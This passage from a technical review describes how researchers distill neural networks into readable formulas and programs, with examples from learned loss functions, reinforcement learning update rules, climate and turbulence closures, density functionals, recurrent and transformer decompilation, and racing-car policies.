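where φ is one of the trained weights. When φ = 1, this is exactly cross-entropy, which always pushes p toward 1. When φ = 1.1, the loss is zero at p = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and rises again above that, so the model learns not to be too confident. A standard technique called label smoothing has a similar effect. With ten classes and a typical setting, it also gives the correct class a target of 0.91.

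Label smoothing requires a calculation for every class, while the evolved formula requires one only for the correct class. Raymond (2025) used this difference in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* to develop a faster and more memory-efficient form of label smoothing. As with DPO, a person studied what a machine had found and based a new method on it.

The example also shows that simplifying a formula for publication can hide its effect. Raymond and colleagues left the trained weights out of their list of formulas to make it more readable, but without φ, a reader can't tell whether this formula pushes the model toward certainty or away from it.

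The researchers also tested two explanations for why learned losses help. The first is that they lead to flatter minima, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. They did for one image network but not for another. The second is that a learned loss works like a change in the learning rate, since doubling a loss doubles every step of gradient descent. That seems to explain part of the gains in earlier studies, some of which reported improvements of up to five percentage points. When Raymond and colleagues tuned the learning rate for cross-entropy, gains that large disappeared, but a smaller improvement remained.

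### DiscoRL and other learned update rules

Newer learned rules replace much more of a reinforcement learning algorithm than its drift function. The most prominent is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind presented in *Nature*. It matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, including games not used in its meta-training. Nobody appears to have published a formula for it. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) still used the released version, Disco103, as a network with fixed weights.

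DiscoRL's network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and returns targets for both the policy and the predictions. The network is hard to distill partly because the predictions contain so many numbers. In Gaspard's agents, one set contains 600, far more than a symbolic search can normally handle.

The second is that these predictions have no preset meaning. An advantage has a definition, so a person can make sense of a formula that contains A, but a formula that contained "prediction 217" would explain little until someone worked out what that prediction stood for. Oh and colleagues have started to work this out, finding that the predictions carry information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the policy will be.

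Memory can also make a learned rule harder to distill. LPG, an earlier learned rule introduced in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), uses an LSTM that reads the agent's experience backward, so its target for one step can depend on everything that happened afterward. Similar memory probably made some learned optimizers harder to distill too.

A recent experiment suggests that restricting a rule enough to make it readable can also remove what makes it interesting. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) meta-trained a recurrent network that updates an agent's policy between matches. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the network learned to make a simple opponent more cooperative by changing the agent's play, and then exploited that opponent.

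For a larger game, the researchers restricted the network to multiplying each part of REINFORCE, a standard update, by a number between −1 and 1. The multipliers all came out at about 1, so the learned rule was just REINFORCE. It placed third of five methods, and Lee and colleagues think the restriction probably kept it from influencing its opponents.

Researchers who want a readable rule can also search for one directly. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search over complete update rules written as programs. Researchers could also train a smaller version of DiscoRL designed for distillation, with few predictions. This may be feasible, since Gaspard meta-trained a DiscoRL-type rule in about 616 GPU-hours, while Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. But Gaspard's rule did worse on most games than DQN, a standard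 algorithm from 2015, so there would be little reason yet to distill it.

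## Equations for the learned parts of physical simulations

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells, often 50 to 100 km wide, and stores one value of each quantity per cell. Clouds and small eddies fit inside a cell but still affect its averages. The model therefore needs a rule that estimates their combined effect from the averages. Climate scientists call this rule a parameterization, and turbulence researchers call it a closure.

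The equations of fluid motion contain products of velocities, and averaging a product loses information. Suppose the velocity rises steadily from 1 to 3 across a cell. The average velocity is 2, and its square is 4, but the average of the squared velocity is 4⅓, so a model that stores only the average velocity misses the extra ⅓.

Neural networks trained on very detailed simulations can do better than the traditional hand-written rules, but they are hard to interpret and sometimes slow. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (Zanna, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) reports that one network for ocean eddies took about ten times as long on ordinary processors as the ocean model's main fluid calculations. A short formula adds almost nothing to the running time.

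An offline test compares a rule's outputs with recorded values. An online test runs the simulation with the rule installed. The rule's errors then change the inputs it receives later, so a rule that does very well offline can still ruin the simulation.

### A formula for cloud cover

In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a formula for the fraction of a grid cell that clouds occupy. They took data from global simulations with cells about 2.5 km wide and averaged it over cells 80 km wide.

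They fitted the formula directly to these data. Zanna and colleagues describe it as distilled from a neural network, but networks only helped to choose the inputs and provided a benchmark. To choose the inputs, the researchers started with none of 24 candidate variables and kept adding the one that most improved a network's predictions. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change in relative humidity with height. PySR then searched for formulas with those five inputs. The chosen formula has three parts:

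f = I₁ + I₂ + I₃

I₁ = a₁ + a₂h + a₃d + (a₄/2)h² + (a₅/2)d²h

I₂ = a₆³(s + 3a₇/2)s²

I₃ = −1 / (w/a₈ + q/a₉ + ε)

Here h is relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, d is temperature minus its average of 257 K, s is the change in relative humidity per kilometer of height, and w and q are the amounts of cloud water and cloud ice. The equation has 10 constants, or 11 in the form that PySR returned.

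- I₁ generally gives more cloud in humid, cool air.
- I₂ adds cloud where humidity drops sharply with height, as it does at the top of thin, low clouds over the ocean. Climate models usually produce too few of these.
- I₃ removes cloud where there is little water or ice.

For example, in air at average temperature with a relative humidity of 90%, no change in humidity with height, and 10 mg of cloud water per kilogram, I₁ is 0.968, I₂ is zero and I₃ is −0.103. The cloud cover is then 86.5%, compared with 34% at average humidity.

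The formula had a mean squared error of 104, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points of cloud cover. A network that used all 24 inputs had an error of 30.5, or about 5.5 percentage points, and the best polynomial had an error of 191. The formula's R² was 0.94, while a network with the same five inputs reached 0.962 and one with only four reached 0.944. The formula therefore lost accuracy partly because it had fewer inputs and partly because PySR didn't find the best function of them.

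Grundner and colleagues also wanted the formula to satisfy seven physical constraints:

- Cloud cover stays between 0 and 100%.
- Air without cloud water or ice has no clouds.
- Cloud cover never falls when relative humidity rises.
- It never falls when cloud water increases.
- It never falls when cloud ice increases.
- It never rises with temperature.
- It changes smoothly.

The researchers count six constraints as satisfied, but the formula doesn't meet all six by itself. They imposed the first two separately, by capping values at the limits and setting cloud cover to zero where there is no water or ice. This second rule creates a jump in 0.35% of the samples without water or ice. They also had to set a minimum for relative humidity, which affects about 1% of samples. The temperature constraint still fails in some conditions. With a formula, a person can find such violations by taking derivatives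 and then repair them. The 24-input network also violated the humidity constraint, above 95% humidity, and would have been much harder to repair.

To test transfer, the researchers applied the formula to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. No method worked well without retuning; every R² was below 0.15. After retuning on one column of air at one time, the formula had a median error of 148, compared with 200 for the best networks. With a year of data from one column, networks with five or six inputs outperformed the formula, and with plenty of data the methods ranked as they had on the original simulations. The formula therefore transferred better than the networks only when there was very little new data.

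### Twenty years in a climate model

In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (2025), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues put the formula into ICON-A, a global atmosphere model. With its original constants, the model produced far too much cloud and large radiation errors. The researchers then adjusted 24 constants, ten of them in the formula, to bring global averages closer to observations. They started with two-day simulations and gradually lengthened them to a year, which reduced the computation needed.

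The retuned model ran for 20 simulated years. Its typical error in cloud cover was 9.9 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the old cloud scheme. The error fell by 76% over the Southern Ocean and by 24% off California. The researchers tuned the old scheme with the same automatic procedure, so the comparison is fair. Rainfall and temperature errors barely changed, and the error in water vapor rose slightly. With the sea surface 4 K warmer, the model also gave plausible changes in cloud, but no observations of such a climate exist to check them against.

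Retuning lowered the constant a₁ from 0.44 to 0.12, and the formula now predicts 60% cloud cover instead of 86.5% for the humid air in the example above. Some of this change probably compensates for errors elsewhere in ICON-A, so the new constants may not suit another model. Retuning didn't change the equation's form, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether its constants describe real clouds. The experiment also didn't include a neural network, so it can't show how much worse the simpler equation performs online than a network.

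### A turbulence formula that fits too easily

Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton published an earlier formula in 2020 for the effect of ocean eddies too small for the grid to resolve. According to *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025), they used 1,000 snapshots from a detailed ocean simulation. They fitted the formula directly to the data, without a neural network. Their method, sparse regression, starts with a fixed list of possible terms, fits a coefficient to each, and repeatedly removes the terms whose coefficients are most uncertain.

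Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, applied the same method to two-dimensional turbulence and to convection, in which a fluid is warmer at the bottom than at the top. For turbulence, the target was the stress τ, which holds the differences between averaged products of velocities and products of averages. From a list of 546 terms, the method consistently selected the same few. For the horizontal component they give

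τₓₓ = (Δ²/12) × [(∂u/∂x)² + (∂u/∂y)²]

where u is the averaged horizontal velocity and Δ is the width over which the researchers averaged. The fitted denominator was about 11.7 for one common type of averaging, and the theoretical value is 12. The formula's stresses had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true ones, and a single snapshot was enough to find it.

Researchers had already derived the formula in the 1970s from a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a point by a straight line plus smaller corrections. If the velocity follows a straight line across the cell, the missing part of the squared velocity is Δ²/12 times the slope squared. In the opening example, the slope is 2/Δ, so the formula gives Δ²/12 × 4/Δ² = ⅓, which is the amount missing from the model.

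This explains why the method found the same kind of formula in two very different flows, with coefficients that didn't depend on the fluid. The formula mostly describes what averaging does to any product of two smoothly varying quantities. When the researchers averaged the data differently, the denominator changed from 12 to 6, and with a third procedure the search found no reliable formula. The "true" stress depends on how researchers prepare the data, so their choice also affects neural networks trained on it.

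### Why the simulations blew up

Jakhar and colleagues then ran simulations with the formula, and all of them became unstable, at every resolution they tried. Fine ripples appeared and grew until the simulation failed. Zanna and Bolton had a similar problem and got stable runs only after weakening the formula's output.

The likely reason in two-dimensional turbulence is that the formula moves no energy between the resolved flow and the small eddies. The rate of transfer at a point is

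P = −(τₓₓSₓₓ + 2τₓᵧSₓᵧ + τᵧᵧSᵧᵧ)

where S is the strain rate, which measures how the flow is stretching. Let a = ∂u/∂x, b = ∂u/∂y and c = ∂v/∂x, where v is the velocity in the other direction. The fluid can't be compressed, so ∂v/∂y = −a. This makes Sₓₓ = a, Sᵧᵧ = −a and 2Sₓᵧ = b + c. With k = Δ²/12, the formula's stresses are

τₓₓ = k(a² + b²),  τₓᵧ = ka(c − b),  τᵧᵧ = k(c² + a²)

Substituting them gives

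P = −k[a(a² + b²) + a(c − b)(c + b) − a(c² + a²)] = 0

The terms in the brackets cancel for all values of a, b and c. In real turbulence, energy flows to the small eddies in some places and comes back in others. The formula reproduces the overall pattern of stress very well, but it gets the alignment between the stress and the stretching wrong everywhere, and the energy transfer depends on that alignment.

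This argument doesn't apply to the convection simulations, because the researchers averaged in only one direction there, so the terms don't cancel. The formula matched the transfer of kinetic energy fairly well, but it did poorly on the return of potential energy from small scales to large ones, which may be why those runs failed.

In 2025, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh, in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, changed how they chose among candidate formulas. They scored each candidate on energy transfer as well as on stress. From 930 possible terms, the search now selected the old formula plus one more group:

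τᵢⱼ = (Δ²/12) Σₖ ∂ₖuᵢ ∂ₖuⱼ + ½(Δ²/12)² Σₖₗ ∂ₖ∂ₗuᵢ ∂ₖ∂ₗuⱼ

Here i and j label the two components of velocity, and ∂ₖ is the slope in direction k. The new group is the next term of the Taylor series. It hardly affects the match to the stress, which was already nearly perfect, but it raises the energy transfer from zero to about 62% of the true amount. Simulations with the longer formula stayed stable when the grid was fine enough to capture 80% of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly it swirls. They also reproduced rare, extreme swirls that standard closures missed.

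The researchers acknowledge that someone could have derived this formula by hand decades ago, but people had turned to other approaches after the earlier version's failures. The researchers tested the formula only in two dimensions.

In distillation, a search that scores formulas by how closely they match a network's outputs could likewise discard a small term that keeps the simulation stable.

### Networks and formulas in an ocean model

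Zanna and Bolton's formula can run stably in a full ocean model when it is smoothed. *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023) describes two smoothed versions. Zanna and colleagues later compared the formula with a neural network in 60-year runs of OM4, a global ocean model with cells about a quarter of a degree wide.

Overall, the formula improved the winter depth of the ocean's well-mixed surface layer more than the network did, but the network had a stronger effect on surface temperature. The network corrected slightly more of the error in the North Atlantic. However, it further warmed the Southern Ocean, which was already too warm in the model, while the formula did not worsen that error. The formula was not distilled from this network, so the comparison doesn't measure what distillation loses.

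The same study does include a distilled formula. Aakash Sane and colleagues had trained a network to predict how strongly the upper ocean mixes at each depth, then distilled equations from it. In OM4, both the network and the equations substantially reduced errors in summer mixed-layer depth, mainly in the tropics and subtropics. Neither had a noticeable effect in winter, and both seem to have increased temperature errors in the tropics. Zanna and colleagues present the results as maps without overall scores, so small differences between the network and the equations are hard to judge.

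Both versions replaced only one poorly known part of an existing mixing scheme and kept the scheme's limits on energy. That probably made stability easier to achieve than in the turbulence experiments, where the formula supplied the entire stress.

In both of these ocean problems, detailed simulations supplied the values to be learned. A network is more useful when nobody has recorded the quantity that the formula should predict, because ordinary symbolic regression then has no values to fit. *Neural Infalling Cloud Equations (NICE)* (2024) put two small networks inside the equations for the mass and velocity of a gas cloud falling through space. Each network supplied one factor whose values were unknown. The researchers trained the networks by solving the equations and comparing the results with the cloud's actual mass and velocity over time. PySR then turned each network into a formula.

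### Distilling a memory

*Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation* (Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues, 2026) contains the best recent online test of a distilled equation. Most parameterizations use only the current state of the atmosphere, but storms also depend on what happened earlier. The researchers trained a network to summarize the recent past, then replaced the network with equations.

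They ran the online test in Lorenz-96, a simple stand-in for the atmosphere (and a different system from the three-variable Lorenz equations). It has eight slow variables, each linked to 32 fast ones that stand for unresolved processes. The procedure was as follows:

1. An encoder network compresses the last 1,000 values of a slow variable, equivalent to about five days of weather, into six numbers. A second network uses these numbers and the current value to predict the effect of the fast variables.
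2. The researchers train another network to predict how the six numbers change from their present values and the slow variable. If a flexible network can't do this, a formula won't either. Its R² was 0.935.
3. They fit equations to the same changes. Linear equations reached an R² of 0.86, so the researchers didn't look for anything more complicated.
4. They remove the encoder, let the equations update the six numbers, and retrain the second network on the result.

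The equations have the form

dz/dt = b + Az + Cx

where z holds the six numbers, x is the slow variable, and b, A and C contain constants. The second network remains in place, so the distilled system is only partly a formula.

The researchers ran each version for 50,000 time units, or roughly 680 years of weather. The table shows how far each version's statistics are from those of the full system, so lower values are better. The first column covers how often each value of the slow variables occurs, and the second covers the system's two main wave patterns. The two columns use different scales.

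| Version | Error in values | Error in wave patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder network | 0.007 | 13 |
| Distilled equations | 0.009 | 24 |
| Recurrent network from an earlier study | 0.04 | 32 |
| No memory, one slow variable as input | about 0.2 | 174 |
| No memory, all eight slow variables as input | about 0.2 | 42 |

The equations kept nearly all of the encoder's advantage in the first column. In the second column, they did worse than the encoder but better than every other version.

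The equations also make it possible to check stability, which would be hard to do with the encoder. The eigenvalues of A determine whether a disturbance to z grows or dies out. All of them have negative real parts, so every disturbance fades, and the slowest halves in about three days. This guarantees that the memory is stable, but not that the whole simulation is.

The result is also encouraging for learned optimizers. Zheng and colleagues distilled LSTMs into formulas that could use only a fixed window of past gradients. Schönfeld and colleagues instead distilled the rule that updates the memory, so their equations can carry information forward indefinitely.

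The team also distilled a memory for predicting rainfall from realistic atmospheric simulations. Linear equations again kept most of the memory's benefit, including a more realistic daily cycle of rain over tropical land. The test was offline, so it doesn't show whether the equations would remain stable in a climate model.

### Formulas for electrons

Quantum chemistry has a similar missing piece. Density functional theory calculates a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons, which takes far less computing than tracking every electron's interactions. One part of the energy, the exchange-correlation term, has no known exact formula that chemists can use in practice, so they approximate it with a rule called a functional.

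Ma, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving symbolic density functionals*, searched for a better functional by evolving formulas. Their program first reconstructed a known functional from scratch. It then started from ωB97M-V, a functional designed by people, and found GAS22, which was more accurate for most types of molecule in a standard test set. The program searched for formulas directly instead of distilling them from a network, and much of GAS22's form comes from ωB97M-V.

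Neural functionals usually have tens of thousands of parameters or more. Skala, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, learns its own description of the electron density and predicts the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemical accuracy. GAS22 is easier to read and to add to existing chemistry software, but their main results come from different test sets, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a formula. A functional like Skala would also be hard to distill because a formula would need inputs that chemists can define, and the network's learned features lack such definitions.

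## Extracting programs where one equation is not enough

A force law takes a fixed list of inputs and returns its answer in one pass, but some networks do jobs that don't fit this pattern. Adding two long numbers means carrying digits from column to column, however many columns there are. A racing driver may need different rules for straights and bends, and a sorting method has to work on lists of any length. A program can do all this because it can store intermediate results, choose between rules and repeat steps. The equations that Schönfeld and colleagues distilled for an atmospheric memory were already close to a program, since a loop has to apply them at every time step.

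Researchers have extracted three main kinds of program from networks:

- A finite state machine has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. A turnstile is a simple example: a coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again.
- Python code can wrap a few formulas in a loop.
- RASP is a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations mirror those of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

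### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction of Python code from recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, applies to networks of the form

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),  yₜ = g(hₜ)

where x is the input, y is the output and h is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network carries from step to step. It works as follows:

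1. **Train a small network.** MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples.
2. **Simplify the weights.** Many sets of weights compute the same function, because one part of the network can undo a rotation or stretch of the hidden state made by another. MIPS uses this freedom to turn as many weights as possible into simple values, then rounds any that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.
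3. **Turn the hidden states into integers.** The recorded states usually form tight clusters, often on a regular grid. If a one-number state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the states 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. **Tabulate the state machine.** With finitely many states and inputs, lookup tables can replace f and g.
5. **Fit formulas and write code.** For bits, MIPS generates several correct Boolean formulas and keeps the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula and then every expression of up to six symbols. It puts the results into a Python template that contains the loop.

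Binary addition shows how the steps fit together. The network receives two strings of ten bits, one column at a time, starting with the smallest digit. The smallest successful network had a hidden state of two numbers. About 10,000 recorded states fell into four clusters, which is the right number for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labeling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11 and kept the one that gave the shortest program. Under that labeling, one bit is the digit to output and the other is the carry. The table then reduces to six cases:

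| Carry from the previous column | Input bits | Output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | one 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | both 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | both 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | one 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | both 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 when at least two are. With more descriptive variable names, the program is

```
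def add(s, t):
    digit, carry = 0, 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        x, y = s[i], t[i]
        digit, carry = x ^ y ^ carry, x + y + carry > 1
        result.append(digit)
    return result
```

where ^ means "exclusive or". To add 3 and 1, the loop reads 1 and 1, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 0. It outputs 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 with the smallest digit first. This is the ripple-carry method that engineers build into circuits, and nobody had given it to the network.

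The researchers then translated the program into Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. There are about a million such pairs, and a test batch covers at most 6% of them. The proof applies only to the program, so the network could still make a mistake on an untested pair.

Correct code isn't always easy to read. The program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each new number, and finally subtracts the result from 884. MIPS produced a formula with six clauses for the "and" of two bits, although `x and y` would have been enough. Simplifying the weights makes programs much easier to read. The program for the sum of the last five numbers contained constants such as 198 and 483 without that step, but just stored the five numbers and added them once the weights were simplified.

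### What MIPS could not extract

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in January 2024, solved 30 when asked to write the code from examples. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. GPT-4 Turbo saw one list of ten inputs and their outputs and had three attempts per task, while the networks trained on millions of examples. The comparison therefore shows that the two approaches succeed on different problems, but it is weak evidence about current language models.

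The 32 successes are more informative as a success rate for extraction, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. Even with a teacher that made no errors on its test, extraction failed about half the time. They identify two main causes:

- **Noisy states.** The clusters were sometimes too blurred or distorted to label reliably. A few wrong integers in the table are enough to prevent an exact formula from fitting. This happened with the difference between two absolute values.
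- **Continuous memory.** Some networks stored a quantity that varied smoothly and so had no clusters to find. This was the problem with finding the most common number in a list.

The search for formulas may have been a third limit. MIPS failed to extract programs for finding the largest and smallest numbers seen so far, although both networks had a hidden state of just one number. Its list of operations had no maximum or minimum, and building one from the others probably takes more than six symbols. The size of the hidden state also mattered, as MIPS failed on all five tasks that needed more than seven numbers in it.

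In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) handled continuous values by redesigning the network. In their Discrete Transformer, attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and small subnetworks, usually with two inputs each, do all the arithmetic. Training gradually restricts each part to definite inputs. The researchers then checked whether each head copied from a fixed distance back or picked the largest or smallest recent value, and ran PySR on each subnetwork. The method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share and also worked on tasks with continuous intermediate values. The parts are simple by design, as in the graph networks that Cranmer and colleagues trained on particles.

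### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, started with transformers with the standard GPT-2 design. Their inputs are sequences of tokens, here letters, digits or whole numbers. Attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions, and a small network in each layer processes every position separately. Each head and small network adds its output to a running list of numbers at that position.

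Their version of RASP has four main operations:

- *Select* gives a score to each pair of positions.
- *Aggregate* averages a variable over the current and earlier positions, with weights based on those scores.
- An *element-wise operation* transforms each position separately.
- *Project* converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The translation relies on multiplying out sums. Let t mark which token is at a position and p mark which position it is. In the first layer, the network represents position i as Etᵢ + Ppᵢ, where E and P are matrices of weights. An attention score combines two positions through another matrix, M:

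(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ M (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ) = tᵢᵀ(EᵀME)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀMP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀME)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀMP)pⱼ

Each of the four terms becomes one *select* line. These lines are easier to read than the individual numbers inside a transformer, which usually have no clear meaning. EᵀME has a row and a column for every token, so a person can look up how strongly one token attends to another.

Layer normalization divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation, which depends on all the terms together, so the sum no longer separates into independent terms. The researchers therefore assume that a fixed constant can replace the standard deviation with almost no effect on the outputs. They prove that the RASP program computes the same function as the transformer if the replacement is exact.

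That program can be enormous. With four heads per layer, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and attention needs a line for every pair of variables. One layer takes 56 lines, and four layers take 16,201,616. The next steps shrink the program:

1. **Causal pruning.** An algorithm replaces connections inside the network with constants and keeps only those that the outputs depend on. It removes whole components first and finer paths later, so it never has to write out the full program. It also fits the constants for layer normalization.
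2. **Replacement by known primitives.** Where possible, the method substitutes a standard operation from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal" or "the position just before this one". It replaced 34% of the *select* operations, 30% of the *project* operations and 19% of the element-wise ones. People have to interpret the rest from plots.
3. **Checking the match.** A program counts as a success if it gives the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. One wrong token anywhere in an answer makes the whole input count as a mismatch.

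The 56-line and 16-million-line programs for finding the most frequent character both shrank to three lines. The three-line program averages all the tokens so far with equal weight, uses the averages as scores and predicts the token with the highest score. In the sequence b a b b c, the letter b scores 0.6, and a and c score 0.2 each.

The copying program is almost as short. It first labels each position with the token before it. To choose the next token, it finds the earlier position whose label matches the current token and copies the token at that position. This works only if no token occurs twice.

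Another program tracks nested brackets up to four deep. It has to count brackets, but averaging gives only their proportions. Every sequence begins with exactly one start marker, so dividing a bracket type's share by the marker's share gives its count. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 0.5 for opening, 0.25 for closing and 0.25 for the marker. The depth is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.25 = 1, which is below the limit of four, so another opening bracket is allowed.

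### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They expected to find simple programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs. These are the results for the 11 algorithmic tasks:

| Task | Accuracy at 101–150 tokens | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 99.7% | yes |
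| More common bit | 100% | yes |
| More common bit, three sequences interleaved | 97.9% | yes |
| Sorting | 100% | yes |
| Counting from one number to another | 99.3% | yes |
| Copying, no token repeated | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying in reverse, no token repeated | 99.6% | yes |
| Copying, no pair of tokens repeated | 99.7% | yes |
| Copying with repeats | 0% | no |
| Parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) | 63.2% | no |
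| Binary addition | 0% | no |

They also tested a transformer for each of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Fourteen of the transformers generalized to longer inputs, and the method decompiled nine of those. It decompiled none of the three that didn't generalize.

The pattern is strong but has exceptions. The researchers trained ten copies on each of the eight solvable tasks, using different random seeds. None of the ten trained on the interleaved task generalized, yet two of them could be decompiled. For five languages, the transformers generalized but could not be decompiled. They depended on layer normalization in a way that the method can't represent, so a failed decompilation doesn't prove that a network has no simple program.

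Decompilation may also fail because the program has to reproduce the transformer's mistakes on long inputs, and those mistakes may follow no simple rule. To check this, the researchers took six transformers that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest inputs, and compared outputs only at the shorter lengths. Three could then be decompiled. The other three still couldn't, so their correct answers also seem to come from a complicated computation.

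Among other tasks, MIPS solved parity and binary addition, using a memory of one or two bits. The input formats differ, but the contrast suggests that a short program is easier to extract when the network's structure suits the algorithm. A recurrent network updates its state at every token, which is what carrying a digit requires, while a transformer with a few layers has no such loop.

### Programs that drive a race car

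Distilling a control policy raises another difficulty because the policy's actions affect the inputs it receives next. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) distilled networks that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The networks read 29 sensors and set the steering and acceleration.

The researchers supplied a sketch, which fixes the general form of the program and leaves the details to the search. Theirs allowed if-then-else branches, with a PID controller in each. A PID controller is a standard engineering rule that adds up three terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The search then repeated these steps:

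1. Drive a lap with the current program and record the sensor readings.
2. Record what the network would have done at each of those readings, and add the pairs to the data.
3. Try programs with a similar structure, fit their constants, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
4. Stop when the program's reward no longer improves.

Step 2 is essential because a slightly wrong program may drift toward a wall, where the network never goes, so recordings of the network's own laps contain no examples of how to recover. Without this step, 12 hours of searching didn't produce a program that could finish a race on either track.

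One of the resulting programs for acceleration was

acceleration = 3.97(c − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of c − r) + 48.79(r′ − r)

Here r is the latest engine speed reading, r′ is the one before it, and c is a target. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the center of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. A reader can see that the program will rarely use the 0.44 target, since the track position normally runs from −1 to 1.

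| Driver | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 54.27 s | 109.66 s |
| Distilled program | 61.56 s | 158.87 s |
| Distilled program without branches | 61.60 s | 165.13 s |
| Program found without a teacher | 127.09 s | none in 12 hours |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. But it steered more smoothly and completed all four tracks it hadn't trained on, while the network crashed on every one. The researchers credit this to the sketch, which restricts the program to sensible controllers. They don't report the variation between training runs, so some of the network's crashes may reflect one badly overfitted network. The dark matter formula also generalized better than its network.

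Verma and colleagues also proved limits on the program's outputs, such as an acceleration between −54.53 and 53.03. They acknowledge that these bounds aren't very useful, because the simulator already cuts off extreme values. The network had three layers of 600 units, which made it too large for the verification tools of the time.

Later researchers changed parts of this approach. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for a program that stays close to the network's policy and avoids unsafe states. Another method alternates between training a network and replacing it with a nearby program. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports that simple programs for swinging up a pendulum did almost as well as the original policies.

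*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) avoids the search. Once we know which units of a ReLU network output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. Each unit can therefore become an if-statement, with linear formulas at the ends of the branches. The number of branches can double with every unit, so the programs are readable only for small networks.

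### A transformer that writes policies

In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) made the search itself much faster. They studied artificial-life agents, simulated creatures that move around a grid, eat grass and reproduce. Each agent has a network of 300 weights that takes 11 inputs, such as the grass in each direction, and chooses whether to move left, up, right or down, or stay put. The weights evolve through random mutation.

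To distill the agents, the researchers pretrained a transformer with 5.4 million weights on 450,100 random formulas, each paired with the actions it produces for random inputs. The transformer takes 64 examples of an agent's behavior and outputs a formula of up to 30 symbols.

They tested the transformer on 243 evolved agents and compared it with a genetic algorithm, which evolves formulas for each agent separately. The transformer took 0.63 seconds per agent on average, or 4.08 seconds when it tracked five candidate formulas at once. In both settings, its average accuracy on new random inputs was higher than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm ran for 45 minutes. Preparing the transformer took about 28 hours of GPU time, so it is worthwhile only when there are many agents to distill.

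One formula from a preliminary experiment was

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

which picks whichever of the four values is largest. The agent moves left, up or right toward the most grass, but moves down once its age, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds all three grass values. The formula chose the same action as the network on 509 of 512 random inputs, or about 99%.

This formula is easy to read, and Wang and colleagues argue that such formulas are easier to follow than even a small decision tree. They support this with an example but did not test it on readers. Their choice of agents probably made the task easier, because they kept only agents that took the action with the largest energy gain at least 75% of the time, and moving toward grass already describes much of that behavior. Random inputs may also differ from the situations that agents actually meet.

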